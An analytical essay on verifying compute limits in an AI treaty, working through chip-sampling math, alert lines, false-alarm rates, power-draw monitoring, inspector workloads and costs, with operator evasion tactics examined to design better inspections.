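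The operator can influence q by changing how many chips do the last stretch. However, Shavit proves that spreading the same work over more chips never lowers the chance of detection, because the expected number of snapshots stays the same and they fall on more chips. If the operator in the 1.1H case did the last stretch on 100,000 chips, it would finish in about six hours, and inspectors would need only about 1,150 readings.

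Slowing down does make the run harder to catch in a single inspection. The operator could move the last stretch to 300 chips and let it run for 88 days. Nearly all of those chips would hold evidence, but there would be so few of them that one inspection would take about 10,000 readings instead of 1,667. However, the run would last almost twice as long, which would give inspectors time to come back. If they read 1,667 chips a month, they would have a 77 percent chance of finding the run by the time it ended.

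Repeated visits also work less well against a run that has only just crossed the threshold. Shavit's plan for 100,000 chips spreads 771 readings over a year, about 64 a month, and assumes that any round can find the run. Suppose a year-long run on 314 of those chips passes the limit ten days before it ends. Rounds before then can't detect the violation, and the first one afterward has a 12 percent chance of finding it. Each later round has the same chance as long as the operator has to keep the logs, but reaching a 90 percent chance overall would take 19 rounds, or more than a year and a half.

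### Ways to close the gap

The easiest remedy is to start investigating before a run reaches the legal limit. Shavit suggests halving H for detection, so that inspectors would treat any snapshot from beyond H/2 as a reason to investigate. A run that ends just over the legal limit spends its last 45 days beyond H/2, which brings the sample back to 941.

The alert line doesn't have to be at half. For the same 90-day run:

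| Alert line | Days between the alert line and the limit | Readings for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the limit | 45 | 941 |
| 75% of the limit | 22.5 | 1,041 |
| 90% of the limit | 9 | 1,569 |

Setting the line at three quarters of 10²⁵ FLOP instead of half requires 100 more readings, but it spares many more lawful developers an investigation. That matters a lot because inspectors will keep encountering lawful developers. A developer who trains a model with 7.5×10²⁴ FLOP over 90 days has broken no rule, but if the line is at half, a sample of 941 has an 88 percent chance of including a snapshot that calls for an investigation.

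The investigation must then establish that the run stopped in time, and inspectors can't confirm that from a transcript that ends before the limit. They could read more chips from the same run. In the 1.01H case, 8.5 percent of the participating chips hold incriminating snapshots, so 34 more readings would give a 95 percent chance of finding one. In the 1.1H case, four would be enough. Inspectors could read the neighbors of the first chip, since a run tends to fill whole servers. Reading all eight chips in a server is useful at this stage because each one takes its snapshots at different moments. But an operator who expects this could run the last stretch of training on chips elsewhere in the building, and the follow-up would find nothing.

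More frequent snapshots would also help, but they slow training. At one snapshot per chip per day, 931 readings would catch the 1.1H run. If the other chips have to wait for each snapshot, training on 3,215 chips would stop every 27 seconds. Bringing the 1.01H run back to 941 readings would take about five snapshots per chip per day, so training would stop every five seconds. Shavit mentions that a central server could trigger the snapshots instead, which would allow fewer of them. However, the operator might swap in harmless weights before passing on the signal.

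A running total would remove the dependence on timing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes pairing accelerators with secure processors that count operations. Each intermediate result would carry a signed receipt for the computing used to produce it, and the receipts going back to the random starting weights would add up to the total for the finished model. Inspectors could then learn the run's size from any chip that worked on it until the end, even if that chip had logged no snapshot in the final days. In the million-chip facility, they would again need to sample 930 chips, however far the run had passed the threshold.

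The companion paper, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), describes two ways to cheat such a counter. An operator could present one long run as several unrelated ones, or do some of the computing elsewhere and bring in the results as ordinary data. To prevent the second trick, the log would record a hash of all outside data, so that an auditor could later confirm, for example, that people and not another model had written it. The log would take up only about 30 megabytes for a million sources.

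Baker and colleagues describe a simpler version, in which the system software attaches a chip-hour count to a certificate for each piece of work. Chip-hours are easier to count than operations, but converting them to FLOP requires assuming a utilization rate, and a 10 percent error in that rate is as large as the overshoot in the second example.

Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart warn that a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP may really have used 1.5×10²⁵ for this reason. That run is over a limit of 1.2×10²⁵ only if the repeated operations count. Even with perfect measurements, inspectors can't judge a 1 percent overshoot until the treaty specifies whether to include repeated operations.

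The counter also has to resist tampering by an operator with physical access to it, as does chip-based logging. For now, the alert line is the best of these remedies. It needs no hardware beyond what snapshots already require, and its main drawback is extra investigations.

### Whether a small overshoot matters

Shavit also says in a footnote that missing a violation smaller than 2H may not matter much. A model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, falls at best logarithmically with computing power, so each doubling lowers the loss by no more than the one before. An operator who stops short of 2H has gained less than one doubling over H.

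One way to measure the gain from exceeding the limit is by how long a law-abiding developer would have to wait for better methods to deliver the same gain. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, an operator who uses (1 + r) times the limit gains as much as one who stays at the limit and waits ln(1 + r) / ln(g) years.

Estimates of g vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives two estimates, about 4 and about 5, based on Meta's LLaMA models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about 10, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, and suggests that much of the gain may come from better data rather than better algorithms.

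| Yearly efficiency gain, g | 1% over the limit | 10% over | 100% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 days | 50 days | 12 months |
| 5 | 2 days | 22 days | 5 months |
| 10 | 2 days | 15 days | 4 months |
| 50 | 1 day | 9 days | 2 months |

On these figures, exceeding the limit by 1 percent saves an operator less than a week of waiting. It's hard to see why an operator would risk a treaty violation for that, though one might exceed the limit by mistake. Using nearly twice the limit would give a lead of four months, which could matter a lot to a company or government in a race.

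The table may also understate what the extra computing is worth under a treaty. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many of the gains credited to new algorithms came from using more computing. It estimates that two innovations, the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and training data, account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains. Both help more at larger scale. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10¹⁶.

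If a treaty limits computing power, these gains may slow too, and a law-abiding developer would need longer to match an overshoot. Epoch AI converts the paper's results into a yearly gain of 2.23 times at 10²³ FLOP. At that rate, matching a doubling of compute would take about ten months. But the experiments stop at 10¹⁸ FLOP, so even that figure is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude.

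Shavit's footnote is weaker on the link between loss and capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) defends loss as a shared yardstick, arguing that training a model to predict data creates the intelligence that later methods merely harness. Perplexity is loss on a different scale, and the perplexities he published for OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 don't track capability very closely. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being released almost three years apart, as thezvi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time must have come from later stages of training and from models that reason before answering.

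Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Capability gains did not speed up as much, according to Radar Digital. So a small change in loss can go with a large change in what a model can do, and vice versa.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models with equal perplexity, scores on a general capability index rose about half as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. Ivanov doubts that the figure necessarily applies to the leading companies' closed models.

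This matters for overshoots because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a run. An operator could pretrain a model to just under the limit and do all the reinforcement learning beyond it. Pretraining loss would not reflect any of the extra work. Nobody outside the companies knows how much capability such a final 10 percent would add. Epoch AI says there isn't enough public data on computing used after pretraining even to establish a trend.

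Still, a factor of less than two is small compared with the disagreement over where the limit should be. The proposals and laws in the million-chip example range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP. Different developers also get different models from the same number of operations. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors and, IT之家 reports, therefore expects a 10²⁵ threshold to affect it more than most other developers. If negotiators fear what a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP can do, their estimate of where the danger begins is probably off by more than 10 percent.

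Shavit's conclusion therefore holds for overshoots of a few percent, though the slow fall in loss is a poor reason for it. It is much less convincing for a run that stops just short of 2H, or for one that does its reinforcement learning at the end. An agency willing to ignore overshoots under 10 percent could do without an alert line and read 1,667 chips per million, provided operators don't move the last part of a run to a few slow chips.

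## Readings that miss a participating chip or accuse an innocent one

To catch a run, inspectors have to select a participating chip and then recognize it as one. Nuclear inspectors assign separate probabilities to the equivalent steps. In *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation*, Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues (2022) calculate the probability of detection from a "selection probability", that inspectors pick a falsified item, and an "identification probability", that their instrument detects the falsification.

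The read sensitivity, q, is the probability that reading a participating chip identifies it. It falls below 1 if logs are damaged, if inspectors overlook signs of tampering, or if chips hold no incriminating snapshot, as often happens when a run crosses the threshold late. The false alarm rate, φ, is the probability that an innocent chip gives a positive reading. This can happen because accidental damage may look like tampering, or because a genuine transcript may fail its test, since repeated training runs never match exactly.

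### How many more readings a weak test needs

As with missing snapshots, a single reading reveals the run with probability qD/N, and the chance that n readings all fail is about

β ≈ (1 − qD/N)ⁿ

If a run uses a small share of the chips and each reading of a participating chip has probability q of detecting it, the 3N/D shortcut becomes 3N/(qD), so the sample grows by a factor of 1/q. Catching a run on 3,215 of a million chips takes about 930 readings if q is 100 percent, 1,240 if it is 75 percent, 1,860 if it is 50 percent and 9,300 if it is 10 percent.

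The exact calculation adds up the cases in which the sample contains y participating chips and inspectors overlook every one of them:

β = Σ [C(D, y) × C(N−D, n−y) / C(N, n)] × (1 − q)ʸ

This is a special case of a formula by Cameron and Baldock that also covers false alarms. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals* applies that formula to shipments of salamanders. If 10 chips out of 1,000 took part, cutting q to 50 percent raises the sample from 258 to about 517. The sample still grows by a factor of 1/q, even though inspectors must read about half the facility.

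Inspectors can make up for an imperfect test by reading more chips only until they run out of chips. In the million-chip facility, catching a run on four chips takes about 527,000 readings with a perfect test. If the test detects a participating chip only half the time (a q of 50 percent), inspectors would need more than a million. Reading every chip once would still miss all four with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent.

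All this assumes that each reading fails independently of the others. Extra readings would not help if a single false transcript could account for every snapshot.

### When inspectors have to go back

Parshall works through the same problem with site visits in place of readings. Suppose an operator splits a run among undeclared sites in the United States, and inspectors visit randomly chosen premises that are large enough to host one. They know how big each site is and have two years to find at least one of them. The number of visits is

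k = N × (1 − β^(1/S)) / d

where N is the number of candidate premises, S is the number of sites in the run and d is the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds. With d equal to 1, this is the IAEA's sample-size formula.

For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and a 95 percent chance of detection, the inspectors need this many visits per year:

| Chips per site | Sites in the run | Every visit succeeds | 75% succeed | 50% succeed |
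|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 13 | 24,112 | 32,149 | 48,224 |
| 128 | 2 | 8,239 | 12,105 | 23,464 |
| 2,048 | 1 | 329 | 785 | 1,525 |

For 16-chip sites, the number of visits is multiplied by exactly 1/d, which is 1.33 when d is 0.75 and 2 when d is 0.5. For comparison, OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, carries out about 30,000 inspections a year.

For 128-chip sites, the number of visits rises by more, to 1.47 times as many if a quarter of visits fail and 2.85 times if half fail. With only two sites to find, inspectors have to visit 78 percent of the candidates even if every visit succeeds. If a quarter of visits fail, visiting every candidate once leaves a 0.25², or 6.25 percent, chance of missing both sites. This is just above the 5 percent target, so inspectors have to revisit 14 percent of the candidates. If half the visits fail, they have to visit every candidate twice and a fifth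 of them a third time.

The number of visits rises most for the single 2,048-chip site, by a factor of 4.6, but that site still takes the fewest visits to find because fewer than a thousand premises could host it.

A return visit helps only if it can find what the first visit missed. Parshall points out that a site missed by one inspection is likely to be hard for the next one to find too, which makes the figures for runs on one or two sites optimistic. The values of d are also assumptions, since nobody has measured how often such a visit would succeed.

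Inspectors looking for a large run in a data center rarely need to read any chip twice. If 3,215 chips are participating, inspectors with a perfect test need to read only 0.093 percent of the stock, so they would need repeat readings only if the test's sensitivity fell to about 0.1 percent.

### False alarms in honest facilities

Now suppose that a reading never misses a participating chip, but that one innocent chip in a thousand gives a positive result. This sounds like an excellent test. In an honest facility, the chance of at least one false alarm is

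1 − (1 − φ)ⁿ

which for 930 readings and a φ of 0.1 percent comes to 61 percent. At a φ of 1 percent, practically every honest facility would have a false alarm, and at 0.01 percent about 9 percent of them would. Keeping the figure to 5 percent requires a φ of about 1 in 18,000.

Poor sensitivity leads to more false alarms, because inspectors compensate by reading more chips. At a sensitivity q of 50 percent, they need 1,860 readings, and 84 percent of honest facilities would have at least one false alarm.

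In a facility with a forbidden run, true and false positives come mixed together. A random reading is positive with probability

q × D/N + φ × (1 − D/N)

the same expression that *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* uses for disease surveys. With a perfect q, inspectors who read 930 chips would find about three participating chips and one innocent one that looks guilty.

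Suppose an agency inspects 1,000 such facilities, of which 100 host a run. About 98 of those 100 and 545 of the other 900 would give at least one positive reading. If the agency accused every operator with a positive reading, about 85 percent of its accusations would be wrong.

According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency in the 1970s identified four quantities that needed numerical goals, including the probability of detection and the probability of a false alarm.

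### What to do after a positive reading

Inspectors could wait for a second positive before they act. To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least two participating chips, they need a sample that contains 4.74 of them on average instead of 3.00. That takes about 1,470 readings, 58 percent more than before. Or they could keep the sample at 930 and read every flagged chip again:

| Rule for acting | Readings | Honest facilities accused, φ = 0.1% | φ = 0.01% |
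|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 930 | 61% | 9% |
| Positives on two chips | 1,470 | 43% | 1% |
| Two positives on one chip, errors independent | 930 plus a few | 0.09% | 0.001% |
| Two positives on one chip, half of false alarms recur | 930 plus a few | 37% | 5% |

Requiring two flagged chips works poorly when φ is 0.1 percent. The larger sample contains about 1.5 false alarms on average, so many honest facilities will have two or more. The rule works much better when false alarms are already rare.

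Re-reading looks far better only if the errors are independent. A smudged serial number or a momentary fault in the reader probably won't recur, but a scratch that looks like tampering will still be there on the second reading. If half of all false alarms persist like this, re-reading lowers the share of accused facilities only from 61 to 37 percent.

Shared errors also undermine the two-chip rule. If an innocent job looks like a forbidden run, it will look that way on every chip it uses, so a job on several thousand chips could easily produce two false positives.

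Re-reading also reduces sensitivity when q is below 1, because inspectors have to recognize a participating chip twice. If q is 90 percent and misses are independent, both readings succeed 81 percent of the time, so inspectors have to sample about 1,150 chips instead of 1,030.

Checking a positive reading with a different method is safer than repeating the same one. When a camera or seal at a nuclear plant indicates a problem, the IAEA verifies the material itself before concluding that any is missing. When records are inconsistent, it first looks for an innocent explanation. For chips, inspectors could follow up a suspicious log with a transcript test, and send a chip that may have been tampered with to a laboratory for examination. A positive reading should start an investigation, and the agency should plan for the number of investigations that its false alarm rate implies.

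Inspectors can also act only when the number of positives exceeds a cut-point, an approach that *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes for animal diseases. With a φ of 0.1 percent, they could read about 2,500 chips and act only if six or more readings are positive, whether true or false. They would catch the run 95 percent of the time and accuse about 4 percent of honest operators. This takes 2.7 times as many readings as acting on one positive, and it again requires the errors to be independent.

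Inspectors also have to know φ, the chip test's false-alarm rate. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints* warns that if health officials think a test gives more false alarms than it does, they will dismiss real cases and may wrongly declare a region free of disease. Inspectors who overestimate φ could similarly miss a training run. If the chip test actually gave no false alarms, the six-positive rule would catch the run only 81 percent of the time. If the true φ were 0.2 percent, inspectors would accuse 38 percent of honest operators.

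By the rule of three, inspectors need about 3,000 readings of chips known to be innocent, with no false alarms, to be 95 percent confident that φ is below 0.1 percent. To be equally confident that φ is below 1 in 18,000, they need about 54,000.

Calculating φ from theory is risky too. Parshall tried a standard statistical test for spotting the regular power fluctuations of AI training on an electricity line. It should have given false alarms in about 0.12 of 120 hours, but it gave them in 37 to 110 hours, depending on the settings. The test assumed constant background noise, but the noise changed from hour to hour. Even one false alarm per line per day, the target for a later version, would mean six million a month across the roughly 200,000 feeder lines in the United States. Combining evidence from many hours would reduce false alarms only if the errors were independent, which the recordings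 didn't establish.

### Monitoring the current that a chip draws

Almost nobody has measured q and φ for a check on AI chips. An experiment from November 2026 comes close, although it measures the electric current flowing into a chip instead of reading its log. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of idling, AI training, inference and other computing.

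In this scheme, the operator declares what the chip will do, and the verifier records the chip's current during that work. A program trained only on these recordings, with no examples of forbidden training, then flags any five-second window that differs from them. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows from forbidden training, including those from five kinds of disguised training.

Kimpson's continuous monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows looked wrong. On the test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

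At that rate, monitoring a million chips would produce about 113,000 false alarms an hour, or 2.7 million a day. Monitoring a random sample of 930 chips would still produce about 105 an hour.

These figures rest on a single alarm in 8.8 hours, which is compatible with anything from about 3,000 to 630,000 alarms an hour across a million chips. The chip was idle when the alarm came. The test included only 0.475 hours of declared inference, and because no alarms occurred in that time, the upper limit for that work is 6.3 alarms per chip per hour. Chips in a busy data center would spend much more of their time on inference than this one did.

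The errors that affect the three-of-five rule are also not independent. While the chip was idle, the program wrongly flagged about 0.1 percent of windows. If those errors were independent, three of five windows would be wrongly flagged about once in three years. But each window starts a second after the previous one and shares most of its data, so one unusual moment can cause several false flags in a row.

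An agency could instead use this method for spot checks. If false alarms are spread evenly over time, watching a chip for about 32 seconds gives a φ of 0.1 percent. The earlier figures then apply, so checking 930 chips would produce at least one false alarm at 61 percent of honest facilities. Unlike a log, which also covers the past, a spot check can detect only training that is under way at that moment.

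An alarm also means only that the work differs from the declaration. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time during undeclared non-AI computing. If an operator forgets to declare a harmless job, the alarm will return on every reading of every chip that runs it, so re-reading the chip or reading a second one would not resolve it. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which leads to an investigation.

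The monitor's sensitivity depends on good recordings of the permitted work. In one test, Kimpson left idling out of the recordings used to train the monitor but included it when setting the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes with no false alarms, so a low false alarm count doesn't show that a monitor works. Testing it on known training revealed the failure, since it flagged only 0.17 percent of the windows. The monitor can also fail to detect training if the recordings contain some, so a verifier has to supervise the recording.

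That last weakness makes the method a poor fit for a compute threshold. An operator allowed to train below the limit would declare some training, and the verifier would have to record it as permitted work. When ordinary full-model training made up 7 percent of the recordings used to train the program, the program no longer flagged any part of a similar training run. The method is better suited to a facility that has promised to do no training. Even there, it is untested at scale, since the experiment used one chip and one small model. The disguises in the experiment were also not designed to defeat this monitor.

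Metering a whole facility's power avoids accumulating false alarms from a million probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that checks for the regular rhythm of training in a facility that has declared only inference. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs at a false alarm rate of 1 percent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it missed training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a full day, it caught at least 87 percent of these disguised runs at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. If each day counts as one test, an honest facility would face a false alarm about once in three years.

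## A year of inspections across ten million chips

Inspectors enforcing a treaty would have to visit many facilities repeatedly. In 2023, Shavit estimated how many people this would take. His scenario was set a few years later, in a world with ten million AI chips, more than five times the 2022 stock, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors in the scenario needed a 90 percent chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere on Earth within 30 days of its end.

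On chips that fast, the run takes about 38,200 chip-days, or 105 chips working for a year, which is one chip in 96,000. Shavit's Equation 1 gives about 232,000 readings a year. (He used the 9.9×10²⁴ FLOP run from his table. Exactly 10²⁵ FLOP would take 229,000.) At 1,000 readings per inspector, they would take 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021, so Shavit concluded that a bureaucracy of similar size could do the work.

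### The estimate with today's chips

The world now has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, by the figure that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, which is twice what Shavit allowed for. The number of inspectors also depends on how fast those chips are. The real stock is a mixture, so the table shows what would happen if every chip were of one kind, with Shavit's other assumptions unchanged:

| Stock | Speed of each chip | Readings per year | Inspectors |
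|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million (Shavit's estimate) | 3 H100s | 232,000 | 232 |
| 20.2 million | 1 H100 | 154,000 | 155 |
| 20.2 million | 2.25 H100s (a B200) | 347,000 | 348 |
| 20.2 million | 3 H100s | 463,000 | 464 |

An agency with 280 inspectors could therefore reliably catch runs as small as 5.5×10²⁴ to 1.7×10²⁵ FLOP. Shavit's conclusion still barely holds for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, like that of the ban in MIRI's draft agreement, would require between 5 and 17 agencies of that size.

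These figures use Shavit's cautious assumption that the chips run at full speed. If the ten million chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilization, 39 inspectors would be enough, even for a 95 percent chance of detection.

However, the rate of 1,000 readings a year per inspector, or about four chips per working day, may be too high. Shavit thinks it is most realistic if operators bring the chips to a central place. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives figures on the IAEA's workload that allow a rough comparison. The agency carried out about 2,900 inspections a year in 2019 and 2020 and checked 25,000 seals. Baker guesses that its inspectors also examined some 140,000 items during inventories. Divided among 280 people, the seals and items come to about 590 each. If chip inspectors worked at that pace, every number in the last column would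 rise by 70 percent.

Baker also made an estimate for AI chips, assuming that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that the world had 2.5 billion chips that could be used for one. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting the violation, inspectors would need to examine 58,000 to 580,000 chips a year. This range includes Shavit's figure even though Baker's stock is 250 times as large. His violations are also much larger, so in both estimates between 4 and 40 chips in a million would be used in a violation.

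### Sampling many facilities as one stock

A government could order several companies to contribute a small share of their chips to a forbidden run. Suppose a run on 3,215 H100s is spread evenly over ten facilities with a million chips each, so that each facility holds about 322 of the run's chips. An agency that judged each facility alone would need about 9,260 readings at each one to have a 95 percent chance of finding part of the run there, or 92,600 readings in all.

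Shavit proposes treating all the operators as one large operator. Of their ten million chips combined, 3,215 took part in the training run, and the agency needs 9,313 readings, or about 930 per facility. Each facility's sample has only a 26 percent chance of including one of those 3,215 chips, but the run goes undetected only if all ten samples miss it. The chance of that is 0.74^10, or about 5 percent.

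As with the strata of a nuclear plant, splitting a run unevenly wouldn't help the operator, because inspectors read the same fraction of chips, 3/D, at every facility. Each facility's sample is no larger than it would be for a run entirely in that building, so pooling takes no extra readings. But 930 clean readings at one facility are weak evidence that it didn't host a tenth of a run.

Pooling is less effective when part of the run is outside the pool. If half the participating chips are in a country that hasn't joined the agreement, the same 9,313 readings catch the run 78 percent of the time. If all of them are in that country, the readings can't catch it.

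Scher and Thiergart expect that a state hiding a run would spread it widely, and that inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small data centers. Sampling from one combined list of chips reduces this work. With one reading per 1,074 chips, a site with 1,000 chips has a 61 percent chance of having at least one chip drawn, so inspectors can skip many small sites in any one round, as long as the operators can't know which ones.

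### Three monthly rounds instead of one visit

Suppose again that a million-chip facility hosts a run on 3,215 chips, and that the run has already passed the legal limit, so that every snapshot from the next 90 days is incriminating. Inspectors could come once, on day 90, and read 930 chips. They could also come on days 30, 60 and 90 and read about a third as many each time:

| Schedule | Readings per visit | Readings in 90 days | Found by day 30 | Found by day 60 | Found by day 90 | Average day of discovery |
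|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One visit | 930 | 930 | – | – | 95% | 90 |
| Every 30 days | 316 | 948 | 62% | 86% | 95% | 43 |
| Every 10 days | 111 | 999 | 58% | 86% | 95% | 33 |

The averages count only the runs that inspectors find. Monthly visits cut the delay by more than half and add 18 readings. The extra readings make up for chips that haven't logged a snapshot yet. At one snapshot every ten days, these are 37 percent of the participating chips on day 10 and 5 percent on day 30.

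The table is for a run that starts the day after an inspection. If the run instead passes the limit halfway between two rounds, inspections fall on days 15, 45 and 75, and inspectors have a 94 percent chance of finding it by day 75. A fourth round on day 105, after the run has ended, raises the chance to 98 percent because the chips still hold their logs.

Monthly inspections require fewer readings per visit than a single annual inspection, but more over the year, because an agency doesn't know when a run will begin and has to keep inspecting every month. At 316 readings a month, the total is about 3,850 a year. A single annual visit with 930 readings would also catch the run 95 percent of the time, as long as operators keep their logs, but it might do so many months after the model was finished.

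The extra readings let the agency find a run sooner. For a given run, the number of readings needed per year is roughly inversely proportional to the time the agency allows for finding it. If the agency can wait a year, 78 readings a month are enough.

Inspectors should probably find the run before it ends. Shavit notes that once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights without leaving a trace and use it on consumer hardware. Inspectors who find the 90-day run on day 43 can still stop it, but after it ends they can only punish the operator.

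More rounds also require more travel. The IAEA's 2,900 inspections a year would cover monthly visits to about 240 sites. In 2023, Baker gathered estimates that there were between 100 and 1,000 large data centers, though he expected far fewer to contain the most advanced chips. Monthly visits to 1,000 sites would take 12,000 inspections a year, about four times the IAEA's number.

### Slower runs and faster runs

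An operator can respond to monthly rounds by using fewer chips for longer. This works well against a single visit. If the run uses 793 chips for a year instead of 3,215 for 90 days, inspectors who take 930 readings in one visit have only a 52 percent chance of catching it. But a year-long run spans twelve monthly rounds instead of three, and at 316 readings per round the chance of detection is again 95 percent. For either run, inspectors have an 86 percent chance of detecting it by the time it is two thirds complete.

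Shavit works this out for any run length. Let b be the share of chips in the original run and s the number of readings that catches it with 90 percent probability. If the operator makes the run k times as long on 1/k as many chips, the chance of detection is

1 − (1 − b/k)^(k·s)

The chance of detection falls slightly as the run gets longer. The drop is greatest for runs that use the largest shares of the chips, and Shavit tries shares of up to 20 percent. At 20 percent, about ten readings give a 90 percent chance of detection. Doubling the run's length lowers that to 89 percent, and making the run 100 times as long lowers it to 87 percent. For a run on 0.32 percent of the chips, the chance falls only from 90 percent to 89.96 percent. Shavit reports a reduction of less than 5 percent in every case.

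The result depends on inspectors visiting at the same rate for as long as the run lasts. An agency that loses its funding after a year would be much less likely to catch a run planned to last four years.

The opposite strategy is to use more chips for less time, in the hope that many of them will finish before they log a snapshot. Shavit's proof about spreading out the last stretch of a run covers this case too, so the chance of detection never falls. The run takes about 289,000 chip-days however the operator divides them, and the number of chips that end up with evidence is

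289,000 × (1 − e^(−f·t)) / t

where t is the number of days each chip works and f is the snapshot rate. This number grows as t shrinks. With 3,215 chips working for 90 days, practically all 3,215 hold evidence. With 32,150 chips working for nine days, only 59 percent do, but that is 19,000 chips. One inspection would then need 156 readings instead of 930.

The printed proof mistakenly omits a logarithm from one of its derivatives. The theorem still holds after the correction. If u is the chance that a chip has logged nothing, the corrected derivative is 1 − u + u ln u, which is positive for every u between 0 and 1.

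Still, an operator who cares more about having the model than about staying hidden may be better off with the fast run. Monthly rounds of 316 readings would catch the nine-day run with 99.8 percent probability, but an operator who started it just after a visit would finish three weeks before the next one. Late detection is enough against the operator Shavit assumes, which cheats only if it can keep looking compliant. If the operator is willing to be caught, inspectors would need to visit every few days or find a way to read the logs remotely.

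### What a reading would cost

Most of the cost of a reading probably comes from the chips it leaves idle. If an inspector costs $250,000 a year, including travel and support, and reads 1,000 chips in that year, the inspector adds $250 to each reading. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 chips out of use for a day. Scher and colleagues used a price of $500,000 for sixteen H100s. Over a working life of five years, that is about $17 per chip per day, so the idle chips add about $1,700 to each reading.

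The 154,000 readings in the estimate for 20.2 million H100s would cost about $300 million a year, at just under $2,000 each. Buying the same chips would cost more than $600 billion. If the operator had to stop only the eight chips in one server, a reading would cost about $390, and the annual bill would fall to $60 million. Sending a server to a neutral site for ten days would raise the cost per reading to about $1,600.

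Stopping 100 chips for each reading would idle 0.21 percent of the world's capacity, or 0.63 percent if the chips were three times as fast and inspectors had to read more of them. By comparison, Baker assumes that the average nuclear energy facility loses two days of production a year to inspections, or 0.55 percent. He warns that all these numbers are extremely rough, but the interruption appears to be about as large, relative to the industry, as the one nuclear operators already accept.

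### Collecting every record remotely

Shavit's full design combines remote reporting with physical sampling. The operator regularly reports the snapshot hashes from all its chips, along with hashes of the matching transcripts. Inspectors then choose a random sample of chips and check in person that those chips' logs are genuine.

If nobody tampered with the logs, the agency wouldn't need to sample chips. A run on 3,215 chips logs a snapshot every four and a half minutes on average, so a daily report would contain incriminating hashes on the first day past the limit, which would be soon enough to catch the nine-day run. Ten million chips would log a million snapshots a day, and at 32 bytes per hash, the daily report for the whole world would be only 32 megabytes. The agency would still have to test transcripts, but it could start with the suspicious ones.

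A state that wanted to cheat would have to falsify the reports from every participating chip, because one genuine log would expose the run. The facility would then contain 3,215 tampered chips, and finding one of them by physical inspection would still take 930 readings. Remote reporting therefore doesn't reduce the sample inspectors need, though it speeds up discovery when the logs are genuine.

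Remote reports might allow the agency to accept less certainty from physical visits. If the reports already deter most operators, inspectors could aim for a 50 percent chance of catching tampering, like the IAEA's medium level, and read 216 chips per million instead of 930. The operator might also make mistakes. If each falsified log had an independent 0.1 percent chance of failing a check, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the 3,215 failed. But an operator who has found a flaw in the firmware can use it on every chip, so the false logs would either all pass or all fail.

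The hardware is not ready for this. For chips that report their own location, Scher and Thiergart worry most that someone could extract the private key a chip uses to sign its messages and then sign false reports. Usage logs would have the same weakness. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) assumes that current chips provide little trustworthy data about their own activity and that a capable adversary can modify the chips. It explores a workaround in which the chip performs specially designed computations and a verifier uses their timing and memory use to infer how heavily the chip is working. Even if this succeeds, the verifier would learn how busy the chip is but not whether its work is legal.

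Commercial tools are at an even earlier stage. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tracks 100,000 chips. That is about 0.5 percent of the world's stock. The tool is meant to help prevent smuggling, and it can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best.

Some researchers would leave the chips alone and put recording devices around them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every wire that carries information into or out of a data center. The taps hash everything that passes. An auditor can later demand the data behind any hash, and the operator must send it to a secure facility for checking. An operator could still train a forbidden model inside the building, but the aim is to make it infeasible to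 get the results out secretly. The traffic recorders in *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would work in much the same way.

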